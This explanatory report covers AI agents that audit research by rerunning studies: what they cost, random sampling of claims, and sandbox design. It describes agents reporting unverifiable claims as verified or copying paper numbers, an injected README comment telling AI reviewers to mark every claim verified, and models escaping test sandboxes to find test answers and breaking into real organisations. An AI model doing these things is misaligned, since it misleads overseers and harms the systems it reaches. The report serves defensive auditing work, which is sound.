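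An auditor who doesn't have the seed can still run the code, but can't expect to get exactly the same number and may need many runs to tell whether the gap is due to chance. If the trace is missing, the auditor may not be able to find out how the result came about, for example whether the system tried one method or fifty. Fixing a seed in the experiment's code doesn't solve this for an AI scientist system, because the language model that plans the research also makes random choices, so a second attempt could lead to a different experiment.

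The claims in such a study may be unverifiable without being false, and counting unverifiable and false claims together hides how much the auditor doesn't know. FabScore's audits counted 21% of claims as fabricated and left 29% undecided. Even if every verdict they reached was right, the true share of fabricated claims could be anywhere from 21% to 50%.

A hospital may have a legal duty to keep its patient records private, and a conference that treats unverifiable results as false would punish it for obeying the law. But if the conference accepts unverifiable results as good enough, authors with something to hide have a reason to withhold their logs. If an audit reports unverifiable results separately from false ones, the conference can ask for missing records without accusing anyone.

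Agents may also report an unverifiable claim as verified. When Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their tests with the original paper included alongside the code and data, Claude Code's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5%. But on the ten impossible tasks, where the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced, its accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%, and Codex's fell from 100% to 90%. The agents tended to copy the number from the paper. MechEvalAgent's replications prevent this by withholding the results.

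## What compute and what isolation does such an auditor need?

The compute costs include both the language model that reads the study and decides what to run, and the computers that run the experiments. Either can be the larger cost, depending on the study. An auditor that runs code also needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code can read, change or reach, because that code is untrusted.

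### Paying for the model

An auditor that only reads papers is cheap to run. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a comparison of AI reviewers on astrophysics papers, the systems billed by model usage cost between $0.34 and $2.41 per paper. Giving Claude Code a structured procedure instead of a short prompt, with the same model and tools, made each review cost about five times as much and take about six times as long.

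Small checks on code cost even less. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three Anthropic models each did 270 reviews of proposed bug fixes. The average review cost 8.6 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, 3.2 cents with Sonnet 5.5 and half a cent with Haiku 5.5. These figures exclude the cost of the rented computers, which the researchers did not record separately.

A whole research project takes much more work. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers and runs new experiments in response to an AI reviewer. Each paper took about nine hours on one graphics processor and cost about $65, most of it for the model. A test on 30 papers cost about $2,000, and the researchers could not afford to extend it to 100. Running new experiments to answer a criticism is close to running probes, though revising a paper is not the same as auditing it. The cost of a thorough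 audit may therefore be closer to $65 than to $2.

Giving the auditor less time to think would save money. OpenAI's code reviewer did well on a small budget, probably because the writer of a program has to get everything right, while a reviewer may need only one good test to find a fault.

But Trębacz and colleagues found that as the budget shrank, the reviewer's performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Saving on the model is therefore riskier when the research comes from an AI scientist system. The test covered only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't show how many other bugs a larger budget would reveal.

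### Paying for the experiments

In fields that rely on heavy simulation, the simulations cost more than the model. *MatHarness* (2026) describes an AI system for materials research whose simulations took about 970 GPU hours and cost far more than the model. At $2 an hour, the GPU time would cost about $1,940. An auditor wouldn't have to repeat all the simulations, because the reported results came from only 58 of the 191 runs. The rest included restarts and tests of the settings.

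Auditors have so far run on modest hardware. Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on a server with a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor, though some experiments took too long to finish.

Huang ran the physics agents on a workstation with about 12 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. At two to four hours per paper, one such machine running continuously would need 9 to 19 days for all 111 papers. The agents stayed within the limit partly by skipping calculations that wouldn't fit, which left gaps in what they checked.

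MechEvalAgent usually needed about an hour or less per study, under half the human average. Bai and colleagues also report that human judges often took more than 3.35 hours on human-made studies. If MechEvalAgent's times are for a single audit, the comparison understates its total time per study, because each study got three audits.

Supervision takes time too. In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), researchers used an AI agent to reproduce experiments on FABRIC, a shared research network. The model cost about $34. The researchers estimate that their own work, which included reading the agent's code, fixing its errors and giving it new instructions, took a quarter to a sixth of the usual time. They made this comparison from memory of similar work and warn that it shows only a rough order of magnitude.

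### A public test with $20 credits

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a public challenge to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference with coding agents. Participants brought their own agents, and the first 750 to join and apply could get $20 of credit for graphics processors (*Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). That is enough for five hours on a processor that costs $4 an hour.

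Each participant published a logbook with the commands, results and failures for each claim, and an automated judge gave the verdicts. Under the rules from Hugging Face (2026), a claim earned two points for a full reproduction or a full refutation, one for a reproduction at "toy" scale, and none otherwise.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and a falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers as fully reproduced. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results, and some refutations turned out to be wrong.

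The 750 credits were worth $15,000 in total, or less than $7 per paper, although participants could also spend their own money. Missing materials and small-scale tests left many claims undecided, and some of the small tests had little to do with the paper. In one example (JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*), the paper being tested was about how language models process very long texts. According to the logbook, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried ten maths problems, twice each, and solved three. The logbook includes an estimate that this would earn a toy-scale point on each of two claims, although the maths problems are no evidence about how models handle long texts.

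### Spending less on reruns

The cheapest evidence is often already in the workspace. *Phantom Gains* (2026) audits claims that language models can improve themselves through further training. Its three main audits cost $1,465, but several of the most important checks cost nothing. Every experiment had begun by testing the same model before its further training, so the saved records showed how much scores vary by chance.

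An auditor can also work out much of the cost before it starts. One comparison in *Phantom Gains* needed 128 answers to each of 1,163 problems at four stages of training, or

1,163 × 128 × 4 ≈ 600,000 answers.

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, so the cost is the number of answers times their average length in tokens times the price per token. If the cost is too high, the auditor can drop a stage of training or ask for fewer answers, and state in advance what the smaller test can detect.

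An auditor can avoid most of the training by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during or after training. Suppose a model took 40 hours to train and takes 10 minutes to test. With the final checkpoint, an auditor can check the reported score in 10 minutes. This would reveal a wrong number in the paper but not a flaw in the training, such as test data among the training data, because the checkpoint comes from that same flawed training. If the researchers also saved a checkpoint after 38 hours, the auditor can rerun the last two hours. If the resulting model differs from the final checkpoint by more than the usual variation between runs, this suggests that the original training used different code, data or settings. The rerun takes 5% of the original training time but tests only that part of the training.

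A paper's conclusion may depend on two or three of its numbers, such as the new method's score and that of its strongest rival. The auditor should rerun those first, even if they take a lot of compute. It can also save money by matching the model to the task. In *MatHarness*, a cheap model checks every step of a project, and an expensive one examines only the steps the cheap one flags. Flaws in unflagged steps never reach the expensive model, so the cheap one should flag a step even on weak evidence of a flaw.

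Smaller runs save the most compute but can miss a flaw. Suppose a paper reports 84% accuracy and the true figure is 82%. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points, so the 2-point gap is easy to detect. With 500 examples, the standard error rises to about 1.7 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

Short runs also miss rare and late failures. If a program has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing at each step, a run of 5,000 steps has a 99.3% chance of exposing the problem, but a run of 200 steps has only an 18% chance. Some failures can't appear early. Suppose a paper claims that its controller never lets a machine overheat, but a small error builds up and makes it overheat after 40,000 steps. A run of 10,000 steps will pass however often the auditor repeats it. Abid reports that short runs in the ICML challenge missed delayed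 counterexamples like this.

The agent guide for Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* challenge told agents to try the code on a small scale first, then run at least one larger experiment for every claim where feasible. Agents had to label anything smaller as a toy run and explain what had prevented a larger one.

### Rerunning a random sample

If an auditor can't afford to rerun every claim, it can pick some at random. Suppose a paper makes 40 claims and 4 of them are false. The auditor misses all four only if they are all among the claims it doesn't rerun. With n reruns, the chance of catching at least one is

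1 − [(40 − n)(39 − n)(38 − n)(37 − n)] / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37).

This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false claim. The table also shows what happens if a rerun does so only 60% of the time, and if the paper has just one false claim.

| Claims rerun | 4 false claims, reruns always expose them | 4 false claims, reruns expose 60% | 1 false claim, reruns always expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 27% | 12.5% |
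| 10 | 70% | 49% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 77% | 50% |

Sampling is therefore likely to catch a paper with many false claims but will often miss a single false claim, so it can't replace rerunning the numbers on which the conclusion depends.

The auditor can start with 10 claims and rerun the other 30 only if one of the first 10 fails. If every rerun is accurate, a sound paper needs 10 reruns, and a paper with four false claims needs an average of 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 31, where 0.7 is the chance that the first 10 include a false claim. If the auditor instead fails on 7% of sound results, like the better agent in Alizadeh and colleagues' tests, and the errors are independent, a sound paper has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in 10 reruns. A second agent should therefore confirm any mismatch before the auditor reruns the other 30.

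Claims from the same script tend to be right or wrong together, so sampling scripts is better than sampling numbers. If eight scripts each produced five of the 40 claims, running all eight scripts may take no more compute than rerunning eight numbers, and it checks all 40. The auditor should also pick its random sample after the authors hand over the workspace, because authors who knew the sample beforehand could tidy up only the claims due to be checked.

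### Why research code is untrusted

A program can normally do whatever the account that runs it can do. Most research code is harmless, but an auditor can't know that in advance, and honest mistakes can also cause damage. A script meant to empty its own output folder may delete another study's files if the path is wrong. Code written by an AI scientist system may never have been read by a human.

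An auditor can run dangerous code without choosing to, because installing a software package can run code, and so can loading a trained model saved in pickle, a common Python file format. Instructions in a workspace may also name a package that doesn't exist, and anyone can then publish a malicious one under that name. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one of the company's models published such a package during a security test that had accidentally been connected to the internet. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

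Unlike ordinary software, an AI auditor may also obey instructions in the text it reads. A README file could include a comment instructing AI reviewers to skip the data checks and mark every claim as verified. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The comment can be hidden on the web page people see but present in the file the agent opens. A program can also print such an instruction while it runs, so checking the files beforehand isn't enough.

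In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly (2026) searched roughly 145 million GitHub discussions, proposed changes and README files for hidden text addressed to AI agents. The search found 2,281 cases in discussions and proposed changes, about 16 per million, and more in the READMEs of 107 projects. Some of the text was an attack on other people's agents, and some tried to steer what agents wrote. But some projects used hidden text to restrict what agents could do or to coordinate their own agents, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as proof of bad intent.

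These rates don't measure how often research auditors will encounter such text. Most people on GitHub gain nothing by fooling an auditor, but researchers who submit a paper might. Bai and colleagues note that some researchers have already put instructions in their papers to raise their scores from AI judges.

Telling the auditor to treat everything in the workspace as evidence, never as instructions, should help, but a model may not always comply. A simple program can list any text hidden from human readers for a person to review. The audit can also require a recorded command and its output for every "verified" verdict, since a sentence in a README can't produce a successful run. Such a sentence could still lead the agent to run an easier test, so someone has to check that the command tests the claim.

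### Building the sandbox

The authors' files should be read-only, and the auditor should work on a copy. This prevents edits like MechEvalAgent's and stops the study's scripts from overwriting the result files that the auditor needs for comparison.

The sandbox should contain no passwords or access keys. This is difficult because the agent needs a key to use its language model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises organisations that run security tests to keep such keys outside the environment and allow only a connection to the model. An auditor can go further and run the agent's own software outside the sandbox, sending in commands and receiving the output, so that the study's code needs no connection.

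The guide for the ICML challenge told agents to leave secrets out of the files they published. But it also suggested passing the participant's Hugging Face access token to the rented computer so that the experiment could upload its results. Any code in the experiment could then read the token. The guide also suggested an alternative, writing results to attached storage, which avoids exposing the token.

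**The network should be off**, or open only to a short list of sources. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can edit files only in a chosen folder, and its commands have no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether Codex may step outside these limits. In a typical batch of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within them, and the second agent approved 713 of the other 720.

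In tests, this reviewing agent blocked 99.3% of actions in which injected text tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It blocked 90.3% of actions in which Codex overstepped on its own, for example by weakening security settings. Testers also found ways to mislead it, and its developers warn against treating it as a guarantee. It also wouldn't stop an auditor from giving a false verdict, because marking every claim as verified doesn't cross any boundary.

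People who get tired of approving requests may also effectively switch the protection off. The same team found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. In a research audit, that rule would let nearly every script in the study run outside it. An auditor needs fewer exceptions than a programmer does, so it is probably safer to set the limits before the audit and refuse any request that goes beyond them.

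Limits on time, memory and spending reduce the damage from ordinary accidents. Huang's agents sometimes started more work than the processor could handle and left programs running that they no longer needed. A time limit should therefore shut down the whole sandbox, not just the agent. Each code review by Anthropic's models had limits of $4 and 60 minutes, and none reached either limit. If an audit reaches a limit, the auditor should report that the check of the claim is unfinished, not that the claim failed to reproduce.

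The auditor should not be able to edit the log of its own work. Software outside the sandbox can record each command, its output and the time, so the auditor can't leave out a failed run or a code change. The ICML challenge's logbook tool recorded the exact command, output and running time automatically. But participants kept the logbook in an ordinary folder, and the guide explained how to update the public version after editing the files directly. A log that participants can edit still helps them remember what they did, but it is weaker evidence if one of them is dishonest.

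Finally, every audit should start in a fresh environment. A package left over from one study can make another study's broken code run, and an old result file can be mistaken for new output. Malicious code could also leave something behind for the next audit. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* used a new container, a package of software that runs separately from the rest of the machine, for each review. It identified each container by a fingerprint of its contents so that others can start from exactly the same one. A virtual machine is usually harder to escape than a container, and so the better choice for code from strangers, because it has its own operating system core instead of sharing the machine's.

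### Getting packages, models and data into a closed sandbox

Most research code relies on internet access to download software packages, trained models and datasets, sometimes halfway through an experiment. Sound code can fail when the network is off, as it did when Ding and colleagues reran software tests offline. An auditor that overlooks this will blame the authors for a problem the sandbox caused.

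The usual solution is to prefetch, which means downloading everything the study's code needs, then running the code with the network off. The auditor reads the study's list of packages and searches the code for the names of models and datasets. A separate program downloads them, records the version and fingerprint of each file, and puts them in a folder that the sandbox can read but not change. If the code needs a file that was not downloaded, the run stops, the program fetches the file, and the auditor restarts the run.

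Some packages run code during installation, so they should be installed inside a sandbox too, with the network already off. Prebuilt packages are safer because they usually only need unpacking. Prefetching also takes disk space and sometimes a lot of time. A dataset of several terabytes may be impractical to copy for each audit, but many audits can share one read-only copy.

An auditor whose network access is limited to well-known sites can still leak data through any of them that accept uploads. A program that can reach GitHub, for example, may be able to post a private dataset there. A download-only copy of the site avoids this. Restricting access also protects the audit, because an agent that can search the web may find the published result and copy it.

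Prefetching can't solve the problem for studies that call a commercial language model while they run. Hugging Face pointed out that the main cost of reproducing some ICML papers was paying for these models, not for graphics processors. The auditor can send its requests through a program outside the sandbox that holds the key, accepts only requests to that model and stops at a spending limit. It can also run a freely available model inside the sandbox. The challenge accepted a similar model as a full reproduction if the original model wasn't the paper's own contribution and the participant documented the change. Substituting a model is reasonable for testing whether a method works in general, but a different score from the substitute is weak evidence that the published number is wrong.

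### Sandboxes that turned out to be open

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that their sandboxes were not sealed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the models were looking for answers to the test they were taking.

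*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent escaped its test environment through a flaw in the service that fetched software packages, the one opening left for downloads. This is a strong argument for finishing the downloads before the study's code starts and then disconnecting the service.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection on, so these models hadn't needed to escape. The instructions said there was no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the company running the tests knew otherwise. The earliest case dated from April, but nobody noticed until July. The first search also missed a fourth incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic later extended the search to 481 million transcripts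 and found no others.

In all these tests, the developers had asked the models to break into computer systems and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. An agent that audits research has no such task, so it is much less likely to do this kind of damage. But any sandbox could have a misconfigured connection, and the study's own code could use it even if the agent behaved perfectly.

Anthropic also warns that agents often look for a workaround when a task is impossible. In a research audit, that task might be reproducing a result whose dataset is missing. The instructions should therefore make clear that "could not check" is an acceptable verdict, so the agent has less reason to search for the data where it shouldn't.

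Both companies have since added more layers of protection. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code that is untrusted or written by a model. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI rearranged its network so that breaking into one program no longer gives an attacker a path to the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing access rights and began using models to attack its own defences continually.

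Anthropic built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company now asks its outside testers to check that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation, and to have the model look for weaknesses under close human supervision. It also recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, it can lead the model to treat a real system as part of the test.

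A research auditor can adopt the most important of these measures with almost no effort. Before each audit, a short script inside the sandbox can try to reach a public website, a package repository and the other machines on the local network. The audit should start only if every attempt fails.
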